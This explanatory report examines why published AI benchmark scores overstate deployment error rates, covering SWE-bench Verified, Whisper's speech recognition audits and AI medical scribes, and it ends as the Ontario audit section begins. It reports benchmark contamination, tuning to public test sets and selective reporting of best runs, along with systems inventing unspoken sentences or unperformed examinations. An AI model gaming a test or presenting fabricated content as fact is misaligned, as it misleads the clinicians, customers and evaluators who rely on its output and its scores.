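# Why benchmark robustness claims diverge from error rates measured in deployment

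## What a robustness claim states and what a field audit measures

Developers of AI systems usually report accuracy as a score on a fixed test, but the same systems often make more errors in deployment. For example, developers routinely publish scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, when they launch a model. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review code changes written by AI agents. The agents' scores on the test were about 24 percentage points higher than the rate at which the maintainers would have accepted the changes, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers also rejecting some good human code.

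Both figures can be correct, because the score measures how often the code passed a set of automated tests, while the maintainers judged whether they wanted the code in their project. Speech recognition, clinical note-taking, translation and medical imaging have similar pairs of figures, and comparing them requires some terms, mostly from statistics and medicine.

### From benchmark to robustness claim

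A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed scoring rule. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) adds that the data and metric together represent some task, and that a research community has adopted them as a shared way to compare systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Programmers fixed these problems years ago, so a system's score on them is useful only as an indication of how well it would fix new bugs.

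Benchmarks are cheap to run, and anyone with access to the test set can rerun them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on them in January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

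A robustness claim is a developer's statement that a system's error rate stays low when speakers, equipment, languages, patients or tasks vary. NIST (2025) uses a similar definition from an international standard, under which a robust system can "maintain its level of performance" when circumstances change. The developer runs the system on one or more benchmarks, chooses which results to publish, and describes them as a forecast of what customers will see. The forecast is the weak step. METR asks, for example, whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of real open-source issues.

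NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample of that universe, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A vendor who uses a benchmark result to predict performance for customers is making a stronger claim than either, since customers' cases may not resemble the benchmark's at all.

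An average error rate is also a poor measure of robustness. Suppose a transcription system gets 4% of words wrong for nine-tenths of the speakers in a test and 14% wrong for the remaining tenth, with everyone speaking for the same length of time. The overall rate is 3.6 + 1.4 = 5%. The vendor can truthfully publish 5%, but speakers in the smaller group will see nearly three times that rate. A robustness claim should include the error rate for each condition, or at least for the worst one.

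### How the error rates work

Every score depends on a reference standard, the answer that the scorer treats as correct. This may be a human transcript, a panel's diagnosis or a suite of software tests. Medical writers used to call it the gold standard, and *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* attributes the change of name to doubts about whether those standards were valid.

Five metrics cover most of the cases in this field. The numbers below are invented. The three medical lines describe the same group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

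| Metric | Definition | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word error rate (WER) | Substituted, deleted and inserted words, divided by the words in the reference transcript | (6 + 3 + 1) / 200 = 5% |
| Sensitivity | Diseased cases that the test flags, divided by all diseased cases | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Specificity | Healthy cases that the test clears, divided by all healthy cases | 810 / 900 = 90% |
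| Positive predictive value | Flagged cases that truly have the condition, divided by all flagged cases | 90 / (90 + 90) = 50% |
| Pass rate | Problems for which every test passes, divided by all problems | 400 / 500 = 80% |

WER gives every word the same weight. Writing "fifteen" in place of "fifty" counts the same as writing "a" in place of "the", though only the first error could harm a patient. WER can also exceed 100%, because a system can insert any number of words that nobody spoke.

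Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% but only 10 people in 1,000 are ill, the test flags 9 of the 10 sick people and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so the positive predictive value is 9 / 108, or about 8%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, with the caveat that study design and population can shift them somewhat. A vendor's published figures of 90% for both can therefore hold in a clinic with this prevalence, even though 11 in 12 positive results there are false.

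The effect is large in practice. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* describes a study that tested seven AI products on chest X-rays from 5,235 patients, 1.4% of whom had a visible lung tumour. Positive predictive value ranged from 1.5% to 28.4%. Even the product with the highest value raised about 2.5 false alarms for each cancer it correctly flagged.

The pass rate comes from an automated grader, which marks each answer right or wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. The model gets a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others check that everything else still works. The model earns credit only if all the tests pass. The grader doesn't check whether the code is readable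 or follows the project's conventions, which maintainers also care about.

### Field audits, simulated tests and monitoring

In a field audit, people independent of the vendor test a system using inputs or outputs from the setting where it is used. They aim to estimate the deployment error rate, which is the share of real uses in which the output is wrong by the standard that matters to the user. In the simplest design, auditors take a sample of real outputs, check each against a reference standard, and count the errors. If they check 200 outputs and find 20% of them wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 14% to 26%, so a small audit can establish only a large gap between benchmark and deployment error rates.

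In a simulated test, people use the system to act out a realistic task. In the pilot of NIST's ARIA evaluation programme, for example, testers chatted with AI applications about television series, meals and travel, following written instructions that opened with phrases such as "Suppose you want to plan a meal". NIST calls this "field testing", but its evaluation plan describes the conditions as "pseudo-real world". Simulated tests capture how people phrase requests and follow them up, which a fixed list of prompts does not. They can't show how often each kind of request comes up in actual use, or how carefully people check an answer when something depends on it.

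In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define post-release monitoring as any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial working operation. They argue for it because most pre-release evaluations take place in controlled environments and because an AI system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Field audits fit this definition, but it is useful to distinguish them from other monitoring by who does the work and what they compare the outputs with. Developers and the organisations that deploy their systems do much of the monitoring themselves, and a log of outputs doesn't include the correct answers. A rise in complaints or corrections shows that something has changed, but measuring an error rate requires checking a sample of outputs against a reference standard.

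| | Where the inputs come from | Who usually runs it | What it yields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | A fixed test set | Developers and researchers | A score that others can reproduce |
| Simulated test | People acting out a task | Researchers and public institutes | Error rates or ratings under staged conditions |
| Field audit | Real use | People independent of the vendor | An estimate of the deployment error rate at one time |
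| Monitoring | Live operation | The developer or the deploying organisation | Signs of change, and an error rate if someone checks the answers |

METR's review falls between these rows. The judges were maintainers from outside the AI companies, but they looked at old issues in a private copy of each project, and no user was waiting for the fix. METR chose this design to vary the standard of judgement while keeping the problems and the agents' code the same.

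### The gap as a sum of four terms

METR's design suggests a general method of starting from the published figure and changing one condition at a time until they all match deployment. Let P be the published error rate and D the deployment error rate. Let e(i, m, u) be a system's error rate on inputs i, scored by measure m, under conditions of use u. Each argument is either b, for the benchmark's version, or d, for the deployment version. Then D = e(d, d, d), and e(b, b, b) is the true benchmark error, which is the rate the system would show on fresh cases of the same kind as the benchmark's, with the same scoring and conditions of use.

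The order of changes here is reporting, inputs, measure, use:

D − P = (e(b, b, b) − P) + (e(d, b, b) − e(b, b, b)) + (e(d, d, b) − e(d, b, b)) + (e(d, d, d) − e(d, d, b))

Each intermediate rate appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except D and P, and the equation holds exactly. The four brackets are:

- **Reporting**, e(b, b, b) − P. The published score may beat the true benchmark error because the vendor selected its best result, or because of contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in the training data.
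- **Inputs**, e(d, b, b) − e(b, b, b). The cases in deployment differ from those in the benchmark.
- **Measure**, e(d, d, b) − e(d, b, b). Users count errors differently from the benchmark's scoring rule.
- **Use**, e(d, d, d) − e(d, d, b). Customers run another version or other settings, or a person reviews the output before anyone relies on it.

Earlier work has made similar splits. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides a change in performance into a part due to a new mix of cases and a part due to a new relation between cases and correct answers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of tuning models to a test set (close to the reporting term) from the effect of a shift in the data (the inputs term) and from sampling error. They rebuilt two image benchmarks, following the original methods as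 closely as they could, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Over-tuning did not seem to explain the drop, because the ranking of the models barely changed and the newer models, which had had the most opportunity for over-tuning, lost less accuracy than the older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. On ImageNet, they could recover almost exactly the original scores by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. If a careful attempt to copy a benchmark can produce an inputs term of 11 points, a hospital or call centre whose data was never meant to match the benchmark should expect an inputs term too.

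A change in the proportion of hard cases is enough to make benchmark results diverge from error rates in deployment. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) shows that when a benchmark's mix of difficulty differs from the mix we want to measure, the benchmark distorts the difference between two models, and in severe cases the worse model scores higher.

### A worked example

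Suppose a company sells software that transcribes doctors' dictated notes and publishes an error rate of 4%, meaning that 4% of the test transcripts contained too many wrong words. The company had tried several configurations and published the best result, and some of the test notes were also in the training data. On new notes of the same kind, the error rate is 6%.

That 6% is an average of 4% for recordings from quiet rooms, which make up nine-tenths of the benchmark, and 24% for noisy ones (3.6 + 2.4). In the clinics that buy the software, 40% of recordings are noisy, so the rate becomes 2.4 + 9.6 = 12%. The clinics also use a different standard, counting a note as wrong only if it gets a drug, dose or diagnosis wrong. Of every 100 notes, 8 that had passed now fail and 3 that had failed for harmless slips now pass, which raises the rate to 17%. The clinics also run a cheaper version of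 the software, which raises it to 20%. Doctors read the drafts before signing and correct 9 of every 20 bad ones, so 11% of signed notes are wrong.

| After changing | Error rate | Term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (published figure) | 4% | |
| Reporting | 6% | +2 |
| Inputs | 12% | +6 |
| Measure | 17% | +5 |
| Use | 11% | −6 |
| Total gap | | +7 |

An auditor who samples the drafts in these clinics will report 20%, and one who samples the signed notes will report 11%. Both are field audits, so auditors have to specify which point in the workflow they sampled.

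The order of the changes affects the individual terms but not the total. Suppose that under the clinics' standard the software gets 7% of quiet notes and 32% of noisy ones wrong, which is consistent with the 17% above. If the measure changes before the inputs, the rate goes from 6% to 9.5% and then to 17%. The measure term shrinks from 5 points to 3.5 and the inputs term grows from 6 to 7.5, because the stricter standard raises the error rate mostly in noisy rooms. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) handles this with the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Over the two orders here, that gives 6.75 points for inputs and 4.25 for measure. A fixed order is simpler and does no harm as long as nobody reads the terms as precise shares of blame.

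Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, applied the one-change-at-a-time method to data from a randomised trial in which people discussed medical cases with language models. Working alone from doctors' complete descriptions, the models identified conditions with 95% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 83% with single messages in patients' own words, and to 64% with back-and-forth conversation. When the people themselves had to name the condition, accuracy was 34%, no better than for people without a model. The first two drops, 31 points together, correspond roughly to the inputs term, and the last drop, 30 points, to the use term. Raman and colleagues conclude that a better benchmark could close only about half of this gap, and that the rest requires experiments with people. They also warn that the numbers may not apply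 in other settings. Within the same trial, accuracy on what kind of care to seek fell from 56% to 44%, a gap of 12 points instead of 61.

### When a benchmark understates performance

Any of the four terms can be negative. In the example, the doctors' corrections made the use term negative, and a vendor that publishes one unlucky run will have a negative reporting term. The inputs term is negative when a benchmark's cases are harder than everyday ones; Zhang and colleagues note that some shifts in the data improve a model's performance. NIST's pilot found differences in both directions. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, a meal-planning application scored 6.30 on fixed prompts and 2.80 with human testers, while a television application scored 2.29 and 4.29. The pilot was small, and the scores with human testers include the testers' own ratings, so the two kinds of score differ in what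 they measure as well as in their inputs.

The measure term can include errors in opposite directions on a single benchmark. METR found it strongly positive on SWE-bench Verified, where maintainers rejected much of the code that had passed the tests. OpenAI audited 138 of that benchmark's problems, chosen because one of its models often failed them, and found that 59.4% had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, in many cases even with a correct fix. Failures on these roughly 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, may be weak evidence about the model. The same audit found that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. This contamination pushes the reporting term the other way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30%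 of tasks are broken in SWE-bench Pro, the intended replacement. Some have overly strict tests that reject working code, and others have tests too thin to catch incomplete fixes. A pass rate combines all of these tasks, so the errors can offset each other and leave a score that looks about right.

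## Speech recognition: Whisper's robustness claim and independent transcription audits

In speech recognition, developers and auditors nearly all report word error rate (WER), so their figures look easy to compare. When OpenAI released Whisper, a publicly downloadable speech recognition system, in September 2022, it claimed that the system's large and varied training data "leads to improved robustness to accents, background noise and technical language". OpenAI also said that Whisper made 50% fewer errors across many datasets than models specialised in LibriSpeech, a popular benchmark of audiobook recordings.

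### What OpenAI tested

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a model trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with whatever transcripts came with it. Developers usually trained earlier models on one part of a benchmark and tested them on another, which Radford and colleagues considered misleading. In 2015, Deep Speech 2 reached a word error rate (WER) of 5.3% on LibriSpeech's "clean" test set, beating the 5.8% reported for people. By 2021 the best WER was 1.4%, yet models trained on LibriSpeech still made far more errors than people did on other recordings. Unlike the models, the human transcribers hadn't practised on hundreds of hours of similar audiobooks, so the two scores measured different skills. Radford and colleagues therefore tested Whisper "zero-shot", without training it on any of the benchmarks'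 own data.

Whisper's developers examined two kinds of robustness. Overall robustness is average performance across many datasets. Effective robustness, a measure from research on image recognition, is how much better a model does on unfamiliar datasets than expected from its score on a reference dataset. Let x be a model's word error rate (WER) on the reference dataset (here LibriSpeech), y its average WER on the other datasets, and β(x) the average WER that ordinary models with the same x get on them. Effective robustness is β(x) − y.

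For a detailed comparison, Radford and colleagues picked a version of wav2vec 2.0, a model trained on LibriSpeech, because its LibriSpeech score matched Whisper's. Some of their results:

| Test set | Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 WER | Whisper WER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| WSJ | Newspaper text read aloud | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Common Voice | Volunteers reading sentences | 29.9% | 9.0% |
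| Switchboard | Phone calls on set topics | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CORAAL | Interviews with African American speakers | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| CallHome | Personal phone calls | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| CHiME-6 | Dinner parties | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| AMI, distant microphone | Meetings | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average of 13 sets, without LibriSpeech clean | | 29.3% | 12.8% |

If we use this one model as the baseline, β(2.7) is 29.3 and Whisper's effective robustness is 29.3 − 12.8 = 16.5 points. The relative reductions in error on the 13 sets average 55.2%, which is consistent with the "50% fewer errors" in the announcement.

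This is strong evidence that Whisper was more robust than LibriSpeech-trained models, but it is little help in judging whether Whisper was accurate enough for a particular use. Whisper's average WER on the other datasets was nearly five times its WER on LibriSpeech, and with a distant microphone it got more than one word in three wrong. Effective robustness also goes up if a model gets worse on LibriSpeech and stays the same elsewhere, because β(x) rises. The smallest Whisper model is somewhat like this, since it had a WER of 6.7% on LibriSpeech but roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other datasets. A customer should look at y, preferably on the single dataset most like their own recordings.

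Radford and colleagues also added pub noise to LibriSpeech recordings and tested Whisper against 14 other models. Many of the others did better than Whisper when the noise was faint, but all of them did worse once the speech was less than ten times as powerful as the noise. Across languages, WER halved for every 16-fold increase in hours of training data, and Radford and colleagues acknowledged that performance was "still quite poor on many languages".

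"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" also compared Whisper with professional transcribers on 25 recordings. Four human services were only a fraction of a percentage point more accurate than Whisper, and a service that combined people with software was 1.15 percentage points more accurate. The sample was small, but it included phone calls and meetings as well as broadcasts.

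In the paper's list of limitations, Radford and colleagues wrote that Whisper sometimes got stuck repeating itself, dropped the first or last words of a passage, or produced a transcript unrelated to the audio, which they called "complete hallucination". These failures became important later, but the paper didn't report how often they happened.

### Telephone calls before Whisper

Whether benchmark WER predicts WER on customers' recordings was already in dispute. *WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of three commercial systems on 50 real call-centre conversations in English. Many of the researchers worked at Avaya, which sells call-centre technology. They also tested the systems on the Switchboard and CallHome benchmarks, so their results allow a rough breakdown of the gap between benchmark and call-centre WER.

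| Recordings | Best published WER | WER of the three commercial systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switchboard | 5% | 10.2–11.6% |
| CallHome | 9% | 15.9–18.6% |
| Real call-centre conversations | | 16.5–19.2% |

Error rates on the real calls were 6 to 8 points higher than on Switchboard but less than one point higher than on CallHome. Nearly the whole gap between Switchboard and the real calls therefore already appears in the published CallHome figure.

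Szymański and colleagues offer two explanations. Researchers usually cut the benchmark into segments of speech beforehand, whereas the commercial systems received five-minute chunks and had to detect the speech themselves. Research systems also usually use a language model (the component that estimates which words are likely to follow each other) fitted to the benchmark's own training set, while a commercial product needs a general one. Both are differences in the conditions of use, and a vendor could remove them by testing the product the way customers run it.

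Error rates also varied by industry, from 13.7% for the best system on one kind of insurance call to 23.3% for the worst system on telecoms calls. Telecoms and booking calls contained more dates, prices, places and product names, which call centres need to get right.

For legal reasons, Szymański and colleagues did not name the systems or the callers' companies and kept the recordings private, so nobody can repeat the test. The systems are also long out of date. Still, two years later, Whisper's WERs of 13.8% on Switchboard and 17.6% on CallHome were not obviously better than those systems' results, although the two teams prepared the text differently. A call-centre manager reading OpenAI's paper would have learned more from the CallHome result than from the 12.8% average.

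### Sentences that nobody spoke

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper hallucinated, meaning that it produced text with no basis in the audio. The study used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive that includes people with aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it hard to express oneself in speech. Interviewers asked participants to talk about their lives, retell fairy tales and describe pictures. The study divided almost 40 hours of recordings from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from controls.

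The researchers found the hallucinations by comparing repeated transcriptions, because invented text usually changed from one run to the next while correctly transcribed words stayed the same. They ran every segment through OpenAI's online service twice, in April and May 2023, and selected segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. They then checked these by hand. In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added a mention of softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added instructions for dipping sticks in egg wash.

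The check confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for controls (p = 0.019). In a smaller sample matched on age, gender, education and other characteristics, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. These figures are probably too low, because the method misses invented text that was the same both times, and Koenecke and colleagues didn't count invented text in other languages.

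They classed 38% of the hallucinated transcripts as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and "false authority" in 8%, with some transcripts in more than one category. False authority includes invented web addresses and phrases such as "Thank you for watching!", which appeared after a sentence about Cinderella. They judged harm from the text alone and didn't track what happened to people who relied on the transcripts.

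Pauses seem to contribute to the hallucinations. Recordings of speakers with aphasia were 41% non-speech, compared with 15% for controls. In a regression, hallucination was more likely in recordings with a larger share of non-speech and in those with more words. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that Whisper's language modelling fills the pauses with text, and that the YouTube phrases come from video transcripts in OpenAI's data.

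Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable hallucinations. This shows that the recordings didn't make hallucination unavoidable. It is weaker evidence about how often the other services hallucinate, because the segments were selected for Whisper's failures, and another system might fail on different ones.

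OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023, and the changes included an option to skip silences. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments that December without the option, only 12 still produced hallucinations. This drop is too large to be explained by the improvement normally seen when retesting cases chosen for their bad results. The original two runs had produced 312 hallucinated transcripts from the 187 segments, so 125 segments must have failed both times. In a random sample of 250 of the original segments, the updated version produced one new hallucination.

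Koenecke and colleagues were independent of OpenAI, but they used recordings of people retelling fairy tales to a researcher, which differ from what most customers record. Their study is therefore closer to an independent benchmark than to a field audit. It shows that the problem existed and affected some speakers more than others, but it doesn't give the rate for other settings, such as business meetings.

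### From one segment to a whole recording

People usually transcribe much more than one sentence, so the chance of a hallucination somewhere in a transcript is higher than the 1.4% rate per segment. If each of n segments has a probability p of containing a hallucination, and the segments are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 segments, or about 17 minutes of audio at the study's average length, that probability is 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%. For harmful hallucinations alone (38% of 1.4%, or about 0.5% per segment), it is about 41%.

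The 1.4% counts segments with hallucinations in either of two runs, whereas a customer normally transcribes a recording once. Two runs over 13,140 segments produced 26,280 transcripts, of which 312 had hallucinations, or 1.2% per run. Using that rate lowers the 76% to about 70%.

The independence assumption probably makes a bigger difference. Segments from one recording share a speaker, a microphone and a room, so hallucinations are likely to cluster. Whisper transcribes long recordings in 30-second windows, and in the set-up that Radford and colleagues recommend, the transcript of each window is fed into the model with the next, so an error in one window can lead to an error in the following one.

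As an extreme example, suppose a fifth of recordings have a hallucination rate of 7% per segment and the rest have none. The average is still 1.4%, but only about 20% of 100-segment recordings contain a hallucination, and those contain about seven each. More generally, if p varies between recordings, the share with at least one hallucination is lower than the formula gives, because (1 − p)ⁿ is convex in p. The expected number of affected segments is 1.4 per hundred whether or not p varies. So 76% is best read as a high estimate for recordings like these, and 1.4 per hundred is the safer figure.

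Invented sentences barely raise WER. The segments averaged about 14 words, so one invented ten-word sentence per 100 segments adds about 10/1,400, or 0.7 points. Koenecke and colleagues mention in their related work that Whisper's WER was in line with expectations, so OpenAI's accuracy figures could be correct even though customers can't learn from them that Whisper invents sentences. This matters especially for products built on speech recognition, such as AI medical scribes, whose users may never see the raw transcript.

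### Six services and speakers with aphasia

In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the same five researchers later used AphasiaBank to compare six commercial services: Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI's Whisper and Rev AI. They used longer segments this time, each containing everything a person said between two of the interviewer's turns. They had 4,342 segments from 321 speakers with aphasia and 1,843 from 216 controls.

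All six services had a higher word error rate (WER) for speakers with aphasia than for controls, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Rev AI had the lowest WER, at 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for controls, and Microsoft had the highest, at 17% and 9%. The gap remained when Mei and colleagues matched the groups on age, gender, ethnicity, education, background noise and number of words.

Mei and colleagues collected all these transcripts in the first two weeks of October 2023, before OpenAI's November update. Google has since released two newer versions of the model they tested, and the other vendors have had three years to change their products. The study is good evidence that a gap was common across the industry in 2023, but it is too old to guide the choice of a supplier now.

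Their main argument is that the usual way of auditing speech recognition has three pitfalls. One is comparing only broad groups. Across the six services, WER averaged 13% for people with fluent aphasia, who can produce whole sentences but with wrong words or sounds, and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words at all. It was about 31% for global aphasia, the most severe type, although only 12 participants had it. Whisper ranked third of the six for anomic aphasia, a mild type, and last for global aphasia, so some people would choose the wrong service if they relied on an average over everyone with aphasia.

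Relying on WER alone is another pitfall. Mei and colleagues confirmed 56 hallucinations by hand, 53 of them in speech from people with aphasia, and put the rate at 0.9% or higher. All 56 came from Whisper and none from the other five services. This comparison is more persuasive than the earlier one, which tested only segments on which Whisper had already failed.

### How text standardisation changes the score

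The remaining pitfall is using a single method of text standardisation, which means cleaning up the transcripts before counting errors. Every audit does some of this so that a missing comma doesn't count as a wrong word. It's less clear whether a correct transcript should include "um", repetitions and abandoned sentences.

Mei and colleagues give an example from a speaker with aphasia. The intended sentence has eight words, "He wanted to, they were having a ball". The speaker produced fifteen, adding two broken-off attempts at "he", a repeated "he", an "um" and an abandoned "they were ball". Two hypothetical services could transcribe this differently. Service A writes only the eight intended words. Service B writes all fifteen but puts "hall" instead of the final "ball".

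| Standardisation | Service A | Service B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None: the reference has all 15 words | 7 deletions / 15 = 47% | 1 substitution / 15 = 7% |
| Full: fillers, fragments and repeats removed from everything | 0 / 8 = 0% | 1 substitution / 8 = 12.5% |

The audio and the services' outputs are identical in both rows, but the ranking reverses. Mei and colleagues found such a reversal between Whisper and Amazon, with Whisper significantly better under minimal standardisation and Amazon significantly better under extensive standardisation. The effect on average WER was modest. For speakers with aphasia, all the standardisation methods gave results within about 2 points of each other, so the choice of method matters mostly when services have similar error rates.

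Which row is right depends on what the transcript is for. Mei and colleagues asked only six people with aphasia, but all six preferred the cleanest version because it best reflected what they had meant to say. A speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery might need every false start. Vendors generally choose a default without asking anyone.

OpenAI's own results depend on these choices too. Radford and colleagues wrote their standardisation software by looking for harmless differences that raised Whisper's WER, such as "you're" in place of "you are", or "$68 million" in place of "sixty-eight million dollars". On several datasets, the software cut WER by up to half. They recognised that it might favour Whisper, so they compared it with an independent project's standardiser. The two gave similar results on most datasets, but on WSJ, CallHome and Switchboard, OpenAI's version reduced Whisper's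 WER significantly more than the independent one did. Ignoring these differences is reasonable for most purposes, but it makes a vendor's WER hard to interpret unless the vendor also publishes its standardisation rules.

### Current benchmark results

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, runs a public ranking that scores speech recognition systems by the same rules. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition). Its text standardisation closely follows Whisper's. By 27 March 2026 the leaderboard covered 86 systems, with separate English rankings for clips of up to 30 seconds and for longer recordings.

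| System | Average WER, short clips | Average WER, long recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21% | 8.34% |
| Rev AI Fusion | 7.12% | 9.54% |
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% |

Cohere's system had the lowest WER on short clips but came fifth on long recordings. Length is only part of the reason, because the long recordings also come from a different mix of sources, including company earnings calls and the CORAAL interviews. The short-clip ranking is a poor guide for a company that wants to transcribe hour-long meetings.

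Accuracy has kept improving since then. In September, 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reported a WER of 1.7% for the model, down from 4.7% for StepFun's previous one. The 1.7% figure comes from a separate index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so it isn't comparable with the percentages in the table.

Developers can also tune their systems to public test sets, and Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination. In May, Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced a partial remedy, the addition of about 30 hours of private recordings, both scripted and conversational, with American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian accents. Developers see only averages over several datasets, which makes it harder to tune a system to any one of them.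 In November, Bezzam's *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced two more varieties of English.

When the private recordings arrived, however, Hugging Face left them out of the default average. The two companies that supplied them also sell speech data to developers, so systems trained on similar data could have an unfair advantage. The precaution was sensible, but it meant that the headline figure, which vendors are most likely to quote, still came from the public test sets.

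The leaderboard has also begun to measure which words a system gets wrong. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a set of 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 values that must be exactly right, such as phone numbers, file paths and email addresses. A language model judges whether each value can be recovered from the transcript. Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a WER of about 10% on these recordings, but Whisper preserved 87.3% of the values and Parakeet 78.8%, so Parakeet lost about two-thirds more of them.

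## AI medical scribes: advertised accuracy, the Ontario audit and the Texas settlement

An AI medical scribe records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the clinical note. Published error rates for scribes are hard to compare, partly because researchers count errors in different units. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models, and reported hallucinations in 1.47% of them. At that rate, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination if errors were independent (1 − 0.9853²⁰), and fewer if they cluster, as Whisper's probably do. Clinicians sign whole notes, so the rate per note is more useful to them. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the study by Asgari and colleagues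 as affiliated with a vendor.

### How a scribe works and where errors enter

An AI scribe records the visit, transcribes it with speech recognition, and passes the transcript to a language model, which writes a note with headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician is supposed to correct this draft before signing it. Errors can enter at every step.

Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes (A, B and C) on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and Scribe C recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Poor audio caused both errors, but the software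 could have marked the missing words as inaudible instead of filling them in.

Speech recognition also gets drug names wrong. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of using a scribe in a heart clinic, mentions a draft in which the stomach drug pantoprazole became "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. Any doctor would notice that error, but a plausible substitute is more dangerous, as when Scribe C replaced Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, with cetirizine, an antihistamine. Some speech recognition systems, including Whisper, have added sentences that nobody spoke.

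The language model can then introduce errors even when the transcript is perfect. Scribes B and C wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had physically examined the patient. In one case, the note recorded a heart tracing as done that day when the doctor still had to arrange it. Scribe A sometimes left out the diagnosis. One doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included the resulting advice without mentioning gastroenteritis.

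Scribe A received written transcripts instead of audio, so it could not mishear anything, yet 21.3% of its notes contained at least one confirmed error. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six products for primary care, also suggests that better transcripts don't always come with better notes. Two products had "good" transcripts and "excellent" notes, while another had an "excellent" transcript and a "good" note. A vendor's word error rate is therefore weak evidence of how good its notes are.

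### The Ontario procurement test

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, drew up a list of approved AI scribes for health-care providers, who can also buy scribes that aren't on it. In May 2026, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* reported how the agency had chosen the 20 approved vendors.

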